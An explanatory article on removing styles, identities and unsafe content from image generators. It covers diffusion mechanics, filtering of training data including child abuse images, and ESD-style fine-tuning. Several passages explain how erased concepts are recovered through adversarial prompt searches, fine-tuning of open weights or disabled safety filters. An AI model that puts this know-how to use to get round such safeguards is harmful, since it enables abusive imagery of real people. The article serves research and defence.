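# Removing styles, identities and unsafe content from image generators

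## How an image generator works and where something can be removed from it

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on captioned pictures from the web, sometimes billions of them, including living painters' work, personal photographs, pornography and copyrighted characters. A trained model can imitate much of this material when prompted. Concept erasure is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing but keeps its other abilities. Developers can pursue the same goal by filtering the training data, steering the model during generation, or blocking prompts and finished pictures.

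Most work on removal goes back to one model, Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and Stability AI publicly released it on August 22, 2022. The release included the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called this the crucial difference from models like OpenAI's DALL-E. The software came with a safety classifier. Users could readily adjust its settings, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains, and could also switch it off. That weakness led Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) to change the weights themselves in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues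 (2023) published another such method around the same time in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) later found in *No Safe Dose* that, on a fixed set of mostly adversarial prompts, the unsafe share of output rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open-weight models released from late 2022 to early 2026.

### From noise to picture

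Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). "Latent" refers to a compressed version of the image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. An encoder network compresses it into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, 16,384 in all, and a decoder network expands the grid back into an image. The heavy computation happens on the small grid.

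That work belongs to the denoiser, in Stable Diffusion a type of network called a U-Net (many newer generators use a transformer instead). To train it, developers take a captioned picture, encode it, add random noise of random strength, and have the network predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction,

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²,

averaged over pictures, noise and steps. Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent at step t, c the encoded caption and ε_θ the denoiser.

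To draw a picture, the program starts with a 64 by 64 grid of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, and a routine called a scheduler uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid. After about 50 rounds, the decoder turns the result into a picture, as Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) explains. The starting noise is generated from a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture each time, so researchers can keep them fixed and compare the pictures a model draws before and after a removal.

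The prompt enters through two further parts. A text encoder turns it into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Stable Diffusion borrows this encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that relates text to images, and its developers left it unchanged during training. The vectors then reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which work with three learned matrices:

Q = W_Q·(image features), K = W_K·(text vectors), V = W_V·(text vectors)

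output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Each location in the image supplies a query (a row of Q), and each text vector supplies a key and a value. The layer compares a location's query with every key, divides the resulting scores by the square root of the key length d, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The location then receives the weighted sum of the values. A location whose query matches the key for "horse" therefore receives mostly the value for "horse". Roughly speaking, a word's key determines where in the image it acts, and its value determines what it contributes there.

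The matrices W_K and W_V operate only on text, so changing them alters how a word affects the picture and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged. Gandikota's group compared two similar pictures of a car, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and the other from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word. Self-attention layers, in which parts of the image exchange information with each other, contributed in both cases. Editing only the cross-attention may well stop the word from producing a car without removing the model's ability to draw one.

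### Guidance

Nearly every system of this kind strengthens the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, e0 with an empty prompt and ep with the user's prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

prediction = e0 + s(ep − e0)

If a number in the grid has e0 = 0.2 and ep = 0.5, and the guidance scale s is 7.5, the default in Hugging Face's software, the prediction becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. At s = 1 it would be 0.5, the prediction for the prompt, and at s = 0 it would be 0.2, the prediction for an empty prompt. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)ep − w·e0, with s = 1 + w, so the same guidance strength can appear as 7.5 in one paper and 6.5 in another.

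A single network can make both predictions because developers leave out the caption for some training examples, 10% of them for the version documented in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*. Guidance doubles the denoiser's computation at each step, and high settings make the pictures less varied. The difference ep − e0 is useful for removal because it is the model's estimate of the direction in which a prompt moves the picture. Subtracting it from the model's prediction moves the picture away from the concept. A program can do this while generating a picture, or a developer can use the result as a training target.

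### Altering a trained model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model for a short while, on new examples or towards a new objective. It takes much less compute than the original training. Kumari and colleagues needed about five minutes per concept.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, further reduces the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, training adjusts only 6,144. Afterwards the user can merge BA into W, which adds no computation when the model runs, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, or keep it as a small separate file. People share such files in growing numbers on Civitai and Hugging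 Face, according to *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025). Developers can use a LoRA to erase a concept from a model, and hobbyists can use one to add a face or style that the model lacked.

The hobbyist gets that chance only if the model's weights are public. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so users see only their prompts and the model's output.

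### Specifying a removal

Before anyone can remove nudity from an image generator, or check that it has been removed, someone has to decide which images count as nudity. The practical way is to name a property of images and a rule that labels any image as having it or not. Friedrich and colleagues formalise this with a labelling function that assigns 1 or 0 to every training image, and a judge, which may be a different function, that does the same for every generated image. The result is the share of images generated from a stated set of prompts that the judge labels 1. A different judge or prompt set gives a different number for the same model, so the specification should include both.

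The rule can use human ratings instead of a classifier. Gandikota's group showed people five real works by a painter next to one other picture and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 5. With a cut-off score, these ratings can be used to label whether a picture is in the painter's style.

The property to be removed belongs to the image, not the prompt, and this distinction matters. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal of erasure as ensuring that prompts that include a concept don't produce images typical of it. A model could meet that condition and still draw naked people for prompts that never mention nudity. Even a rule about images leaves hard cases, such as Spiderman, the example Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A rule that covers only copyrighted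 pictures of the character misses people in Halloween costumes, while one broad enough to include spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would make the model far less useful.

The specification then needs three names:

- The target concept is what should disappear, such as Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes.
- The anchor concept is what the model should draw in its place, here an ordinary cat. Kumari and colleagues advise choosing something broader than the target or similar to it.
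- The preserved concepts are what must come out unchanged, here other breeds of cat.

When developers test whether other concepts survive a removal, they tend to choose ones that are too easy to preserve. Earlier tests mostly used random objects unrelated to the target, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that adds visually similar ones. Damage is most likely in concepts similar to the target. When Kumari's group first tried simply training the model to do badly on pictures of the target, it also got worse at closely related concepts.

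The last item is the person whom the removal must withstand. An ordinary user types what they want to see and doesn't try to get around the removal. A list of prompts, some naming the concept and some only likely to evoke it, is a fair test for this user but a poor one for anyone more determined. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), erased models still produce the target concept under indirect, compositional or adversarial prompts, so fixed lists can overestimate how well a removal works.

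Crafting prompts, by hand or automatically, changes only the model's input. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes the usual automated search for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match the original model's.

Someone who has the weights can change the model itself. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) describes an attacker who has the erased model's weights, a prompt for the target, enough computing power to update the model, and the original model, which is still public. The attacker doesn't need a collection of target pictures or any knowledge of how the erasure worked. A removal that is good enough for ordinary use may give no protection against this attacker, and developers who release weights should assume that such attackers exist.

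### What kind of thing is the target?

Users can usually request a style by naming the artist. Gandikota's group removed Van Gogh's style by changing only the cross-attention layers, which erased it when the prompt named him and left other styles nearly unchanged. Changing the other layers also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. After the narrower edit, a prompt that describes the style without naming him may still produce it.

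Nudity, by contrast, appears even when prompts do not ask for it, so the same researchers got their best results by changing the layers outside cross-attention. What counts as unsafe is also a matter of policy, and two reasonable classifiers will label some images differently.

An object such as a car is easier to label, but it appears in many scenes that the generator should still be able to produce. A real person has both a name and a face, and cares about the face. A sound rule for removing a person should therefore be based on likeness, whatever the prompt, and the preserved set should include other people, especially those who look similar or share part of the name.

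A single memorized image is the narrowest target for removal, but it is hard to isolate by prompt because different prompts can produce the same image. Kumari and colleagues wrote anchor prompts meant to give similar content without the copy, but many still produced it. They had to treat the prompts that did so most often as targets too, and filter the remaining training images by similarity to the memorized one. Removal succeeds when the model stops producing near-duplicates, even if it can still depict the same subject.

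### Four places to intervene

| Place | What the developer does | Cost | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deletes matching images before training | A full training run, plus labelling | Anyone with the weights, by fine-tuning |
| Weights | Fine-tunes the trained model or edits it directly | Minutes per concept in early methods; possible damage to neighbouring concepts | Anyone with the weights, by further training or by returning to a public original |
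| Generation process | Steers the predictions at each step | No retraining of the generator; often extra computation per picture | Anyone who runs the code |
| Input and output filters | Blocks prompts or finished pictures | A classifier, a check per picture, and some wrongly blocked requests | Anyone who runs the code |

The last column is very different for a closed model. Users of a closed service cannot switch off its filter or fine-tune its weights, so a filter there can be a serious measure, and the main opponent is someone who crafts prompts to get past it. Someone running a model on a home computer can easily remove the filter. An output filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a system may still contain knowledge of Spiderman after its generator has lost it.

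Gandikota's group claimed in 2023 that their weight edits would hold even against users with access to the weights. Attacks have since recovered supposedly erased concepts from many edited models. Weight edits also assume that a concept is at least partly separable from others inside the model, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) spell out in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. Where it is not, the developer has to choose between an incomplete removal and a damaged model. Filtering the training data does not give permanent protection either. Friedrich and colleagues took a model trained without any images labelled unsafe and fine-tuned it on a small, entirely safe collection, without trying to undo the filtering. Its unsafe output still rose by 8.7 percentage points.

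Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the usual reference standard, because a picture that was never in the training set cannot have influenced the weights. Every faster method for removing the influence of data is an attempt to approximate the retrained model. Retraining is rarely practical, however. CompVis reports 150,000 hours of A100 graphics-card time for the first version of Stable Diffusion, or about 24 days on the 256 cards its developers used. Each batch of removal requests would require a new run. The developer would also have to find every relevant picture, and an artist's style may come from a large and unknown part of the collection.

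Another reason Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks is that retraining removes the influence of particular data but does not guarantee what the new model will draw. A generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman can still produce something close to one from the remaining data. Weight edits and filters make the unwanted picture less likely but do not change which data the model was trained on. These methods would probably not satisfy a law that requires the deletion of particular training data, but they might resolve a complaint about what users can draw, where retraining might not.

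## Filtering the training data

A developer who has not yet trained a model can filter the training data first and avoid retraining later. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four choices: which concepts to remove, how to define them, how to detect them, and which parts of the model to train from scratch.

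### Choosing what to remove

Deleting pictures of the unwanted thing is often not enough, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using small diffusion models and pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The researchers trained the models on only some of the eight combinations, and the models learned to draw others as well.

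Okawa's group scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, its colour and its size were right. If each probability is 0.5, the score is only 0.125, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.73. The ability to combine concepts therefore appears rather suddenly, once the model has nearly mastered every part. It takes much more training to appear when the concepts are rare in the data. The researchers caution that results from such simple pictures may not carry over to large models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours but had trouble doing the same with pandas. Still, *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports similar abilities in a model trained on photographs of faces. With some extra steering, the model produced combinations of attributes absent from its training set.

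US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as sexually explicit imagery of anyone under 18, which combines two concepts, children and sexually explicit conduct. A model that learned these concepts from separate pictures might combine them even if its training data contained no CSAM. To prevent this, a developer has to remove all images of at least one of the two concepts, which also removes any CSAM. A more drastic option is to remove all images of people, though few users would want the resulting model. OpenAI did this for a version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, and then could not get it to draw people.

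Creţu's group chose to remove images of children rather than images of sexually explicit conduct, which is harder to define. They count anyone under 18 as a child, and they include paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of a body. A filter that recognised only photographed faces would leave plenty of other images from which a model could learn the concept.

Developers commonly train only the denoiser from scratch and reuse a pretrained text encoder and image autoencoder. If the text encoder was trained on unfiltered data, the new model still contains what the encoder learned about the removed concept.

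### The filters of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained classifiers on them. People then labelled pictures that the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and pictures similar to ones they tended to miss. OpenAI set the final thresholds to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not break OpenAI's rules. (OpenAI separately removed near-duplicates, to keep the model from copying its training pictures.)

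The filters also changed who appeared in the data. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man", and a test model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Another classifier estimated the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. A picture with a probability of 0.8 was four times as typical of the unfiltered data (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so it counted four times. This reduced the change for both words to about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company still made its filters less selective for the next version, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

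Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It filtered the training data with a detector that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. The detector came from LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the data. Stability AI first set the threshold for removal at 0.1. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter removed so many ordinary pictures of people that users had to work harder to generate good ones. Within weeks the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further on the larger collection to produce version 2.1.

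Some users objected to any such filter. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that no critic had explained why a published model should include both adult content and images of children, a concern because a model trained on both could combine them. He added that users could fine-tune adult content back in, according to The Decoder. Later tests found that version 2 models could produce explicit pictures even without fine-tuning.

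Comparing versions 1 and 2 is a poor way to judge the filter, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder. Users noticed that artists' names no longer had the desired effect, and many suspected that the company had deleted the artists' work. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque said this was due to how the model encodes and retrieves data, and that only the change in nudity came from cleaning the data.

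### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the source of much of Stable Diffusion's training data, is a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched it for child sexual abuse images. Thiel compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the pictures with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more candidates. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, as 404 Media reported, and outside parties confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately.

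In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION matched the data against about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead by then. Hash matching let LAION do this without opening a link or looking at a picture, but it can only find images that someone has already identified. LAION therefore also deleted 65 million entries whose image had an unsafe score above 0.95 and whose text contained suspicious words. A stricter version uses a threshold of 0.45 to remove most adult content as well, which removes 176 million entries, or 3%. LAION's earlier filters had let the abuse images through, and it concluded that classifiers alone are not reliable enough for this purpose.

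The confirmed links made up 0.000017% of the dataset, so their effect on what a model can draw is hard to judge. Fortune (2023) reported that some victims appear in several pictures, and repetition makes it easier for a model to learn a particular face. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimates that Stable Diffusion models begin to imitate a person or an artistic style after roughly 200 to 600 training images. But a model that can combine concepts can produce new abuse images without training on any. The strongest reasons to remove abuse images from the dataset are the law and the harm to the people they show.

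Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel called for the withdrawal of these "tainted models", and Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that week, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### How much does unsafe data matter?

Companies change many things between versions, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of a filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues isolated it by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled the pictures in nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm, and flagged 96,000 of 7.94 million as unsafe. The researchers repeated unsafe pictures to reach the higher shares, then generated 10,000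 pictures with each model.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

As unsafe pictures are added to the training data, unsafe output rises quickly at first and then levels off. The 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into almost eight million others, but to 26.2% when mixed into one million. With the share fixed at 1.2%, models trained on one million and eight million pictures did not differ significantly in unsafe output. The proportion of unsafe pictures therefore matters more than their number, at least for a fixed amount of training. (The smallest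 collection did worse, perhaps because it lacked variety.) In a separate run with 0.6% unsafe data, training for twice as long doubled the exposure to unsafe pictures but raised unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts, which made up 9,000 of the 10,000. For these, unsafe output rose from 18.3% with fully filtered data to 29.2% at the highest share. For the 1,000 harmless prompts, it was about 1% with every model, roughly the classifier's error rate. OpenAI had worried that unfiltered data might lead to explicit pictures for innocuous prompts, but there was no sign of that in this experiment. However, most of the captions used were detailed and machine-written, whereas captions from the web often describe a picture badly, so the result may not hold for every model.

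The effect also depended on the type of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those pictures added to unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Filtering had the strongest effect on sexual content and nudity. It had no clear effect on hate and self-harm, probably because these two depend more on context than on what any single object looks like.

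A model trained on data filtered to remove unsafe pictures still produced them in 16.6% of cases. In case the filter had missed some, Friedrich's group removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the data, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. The training pictures were mostly AI-generated, but that did not explain the result either, because the rate was even higher, 23.1%, with filtered real photographs. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate to 9.6%. But the rate did not fall when the researchers kept the original encoder and removed the direction in its output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. They conclude that the denoiser itself composes unsafe pictures from harmless parts. This is an argument by elimination, but it fits what Okawa's group found with shapes.

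Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Friedrich's group repeated the training and generation with different random seeds, the filtered model's results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The averages were 17.7% with filtered data and 21.8% with the original data, so filtering does help. A three-point difference between single runs, such as the one from the stricter filter, is less certain.

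Fine-tuning on safe pictures took the cleanest model from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the level of a model trained on 5% unsafe data. The fine-tuning collection had only about 3,000 pictures, chosen for their beauty. Models trained on unsafe data also got worse, so the cleanest one kept part of its lead. Fine-tuning may have caused these increases by making pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones, so that classifiers recognise more of them.

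Better image quality might also explain some of the rise in unsafe output across 17 open-weight models. Hateful and self-harm content rose most steeply while nudity stayed flat, as one would expect if developers filtered little besides sexual content.

### Removing an ingredient

Friedrich's group deleted the unwanted pictures. Creţu's group instead tested removing one element of an unwanted combination, in this case children. They first checked whether a developer can find all the pictures of children, comparing more than 20 detectors on 10,000 captioned pictures of people. The best detector that used only captions found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best that used only images found 87.9%. Combining an image model with a list of 556 words raised this to 93.9%, but the combination also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, partly because the listed words could match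 parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

A detector that finds 94% of the pictures of children in a web-sized collection can still miss millions. The English part of LAION-5B has 2.32 billion pictures. If 7% of them show children, as in one of the smaller datasets that Creţu's group used, that makes about 162 million, and the detector would miss almost 10 million of them. Verma's group estimated that a few hundred pictures are enough for a model to imitate one person or style. "Child" is a much broader concept, but 10 million examples are probably more than enough to learn it.

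The researchers could not ethically or legally test whether a model could produce CSAM, so they tested a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. The filter was meant to remove children from the training data, while glasses stood for the content that would remain. They trained models with Stable Diffusion's architecture from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, one of about 2.3 million pictures and the other of about 34 million. Human raters then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

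To express how hard the target is to produce, Creţu's group calculated how many pictures someone must generate to get at least one success. If each picture succeeds with probability r, then n pictures all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

The difficulty is the smallest n for which this probability reaches 95%. With r = 0.23, eleven pictures give 1 − 0.77^11 = 94.4% and twelve give 95.7%, so the difficulty is 12. For small r, it is roughly 3/r. Even if a filter lowered r to one in a thousand, the difficulty would be only about 3,000 pictures, which would take around four hours to generate at five seconds each.

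With plain prompts, the filtered models required 12 pictures for the smaller dataset and 9 for the larger one. An automated search for better prompts lowered these numbers to 9 and 7. Filtering also made the children in the pictures look older, raising their average apparent age with plain prompts from about 7 to about 15. A short fine-tuning on pictures of children largely undid the protection. One filtered model then needed only one more picture than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more, although the children still looked somewhat older.

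Better detection would not solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon introduced after the model's release. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the denoiser and text encoder on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

Filtering also damaged related concepts. The model trained on the larger dataset, of pictures with faces, became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures with faces show children. Both filtered models drew older-looking mothers, and one produced more paintings and fewer photographs when asked for a woman or a mother. A filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these problems but caused others. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly did not reflect this damage. This weakens one of the more encouraging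 results in *No Safe Dose*, that filtering did no measurable harm, because Friedrich's group also relied on overall measures and did not test individual related concepts.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute, and a more complex combination may be harder for a model to produce. Creţu's group also trained on far less data than commercial developers use. They expect filtering to be even less effective on larger datasets, because more pictures would slip through, but they tested only two dataset sizes.

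### When is filtering worth its cost?

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of filtering, mainly because they measure different things. Friedrich's group measured the share of unsafe pictures over a fixed set of prompts, and Creţu's group measured how long a persistent person needs to succeed once. The formula relates these measures. Removing the unsafe data, originally 1.2% of the total, lowered unsafe output under adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%. A company would see a fifth fewer unsafe pictures from users who try to get them, while a single user who keeps trying at those average rates would need 15 attempts instead of 12.

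Filtering is therefore most useful to a developer who is training a model anyway, keeps the weights private and can block users who keep trying to generate the filtered content. It works better for categories that are easy to recognise by sight, such as nudity, than for hate or self-harm. However, labelling the pictures takes a lot of computing time. Friedrich's group needed about 370 GPU-hours to label 7.94 million pictures. At that rate, labelling 2.32 billion would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours, over two-thirds of the number used to train the first Stable Diffusion, though the hardware was different. A smaller classifier would need less computing time but would probably miss more.

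The case is weaker for open-weight models. Creţu's group conclude that filtering out children gives no protection there, because fine-tuning reverses it. Friedrich's group still consider data filtering more durable than a filter that runs during generation, which users can remove. Both can be right, because a filtered model takes some extra work to misuse, which may discourage casual users but not determined ones. That benefit alone makes it hard to justify removing a concept as common as children, given the damage to other concepts. Filtering out images that match lists of known abuse images is much easier to justify, because it removes very little else and avoids training on pictures of real victims.

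## Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer can fine-tune a finished model to stop drawing the target concept. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues did this with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it. Later methods mostly keep ESD's plan and change one of its choices: which weights to train, what the model should draw instead, how to protect other concepts, or which denoising steps to alter.

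### How ESD works

ESD aims for a model that draws each image x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(x) is the probability that the original model draws x, P_old(c | x) is the probability that the concept c describes x, and η sets the strength of the removal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw two pictures, one in Van Gogh's style with P_old(c | x) = 0.9 and one ordinary photograph with P_old(c | x) = 0.01. The new model should draw the photograph 90 times as often as the Van Gogh-style picture with η = 1, and 8,100 times as often with η = 2.

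Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for whole images. But a denoiser does estimate the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable, which is the gradient of the log probability. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η ∇log P_old(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). The factor P(c) does not depend on the image, so it drops out of the gradient, and this leaves

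∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η(∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x))

At any given noise level, the predicted noise is proportional to the gradient with the sign reversed. The same formula therefore works for noise predictions:

target = e0 − η(ec − e0)

where e0 is the original model's prediction with an empty prompt and ec its prediction with the concept's name. This is the rule for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. ESD trains the model to predict this target when the prompt is the concept's name, with the loss

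‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − target‖².

The formula is a good motivation for the method, but it doesn't guarantee the result. The derivation is about all the images a model draws, while the training directly changes only the predictions for one prompt.

The training loop has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other.
2. Start from random noise and partly denoise it with the trainable copy, using the concept's name as the prompt.
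3. Run the frozen copy twice on the result, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and compute the target from the two predictions.
4. Adjust the trainable weights slightly to bring their prediction for the name closer to the target.

Gandikota's group repeated this 1,000 times, with one image at a time.

In the earlier guidance example, the model predicted 0.2 for one number in the grid with an empty prompt (e0) and 0.5 with the prompt. If that prompt is the concept to erase and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. When a user later types the concept's name, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, which is 2.25 below the empty-prompt prediction. The original model gave 2.45, which is the same distance above it. With η = 3, the target is −0.7 and the guided prediction is −6.55. Guidance amplifies the removal as much as it used to amplify the concept, which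 may be one reason strong settings damage pictures.

### What ESD removed

To test ESD on styles, Gandikota and colleagues erased four artists and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, one at a time. Thirteen people each gave about 170 ratings, comparing pictures with five genuine works on the five-point scale described earlier. Other genuine works by the same artist scored 3.85 on average, works by a similar artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. After ESD, the imitations scored 1.12. Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, which steer the unedited model during generation, lowered the score only to 2.00 and 2.22.

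A score of 1.12 is far below that of a similar human artist, so ESD apparently removed much more than what distinguishes an artist from others in the same genre. One might expect this from a method that pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it.

To test the removal of nudity, the researchers used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from the retrained version 2.0, and 134 after ESD with η = 1. Raising the strength η from 1 to 3 and then 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 88% and 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% and 34%.

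Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. Gandikota's group made ten models, each with one class erased, such as golf balls or churches, and generated 500 pictures of each class with each model. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. But recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns reduced their recognition to 0.4%, but also reduced recognition of the other objects to 49.4%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after they were erased, because the model sometimes removed only the crosses and kept the building.

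### Which weights should change?

Gandikota and colleagues call the version that trains only the cross-attention layers ESD-x and the version that trains the other layers ESD-u. They used ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity. A later experiment supports using ESD-u for nudity. When Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) ran ESD on the cross-attention layers alone in *CoreUnlearn*, detections of exposed body parts on I2P prompts fell by 68%, compared with 83% for ESD-u in the original work. Other differences between the two experiments may explain part of the gap.

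The evidence is less clear for objects. Gandikota's group used ESD-u, but in Zhao's experiments the cross-attention version removed objects about as well and lowered the other objects' scores by only nine percentage points instead of fifteen. However, Gandikota's test prompts named the object, and a cross-attention edit should do best on such prompts. ESD-u might do better on prompts that describe an object, such as a French horn, without naming it.

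A developer can also choose individual weights to train. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that computes the gradient of the loss on pictures of the target, which measures how strongly each weight affects that loss, and then trains only the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights. A mask M of zeros and ones restricts the LoRA to the selected positions, so a layer computes Wx + ((BA) ⊙ M)x, where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

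The idea is plausible, since there is no reason to change a weight that does little for the target. But Mola and colleagues set the sparsity to 0% in their main benchmark, so they trained all the weights of the add-on. Their good results on that benchmark are therefore not evidence that selecting weights helps.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) instead allows every weight to change but makes some changes expensive. It comes from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. The method adds a penalty of the form

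Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much weight i matters to what the model already knows. If one weight has F = 10 and another F = 0.1, moving the first by 0.1 costs as much as moving the second by 1. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for each pair of weights, far too many for a large model, so practical methods use approximations such as this one, which keeps a single number per weight.

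### What should the model draw instead?

With ESD, the developer doesn't have to make this decision, because the target follows from the concept's name. The drawback is that nobody chooses the replacement. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated.

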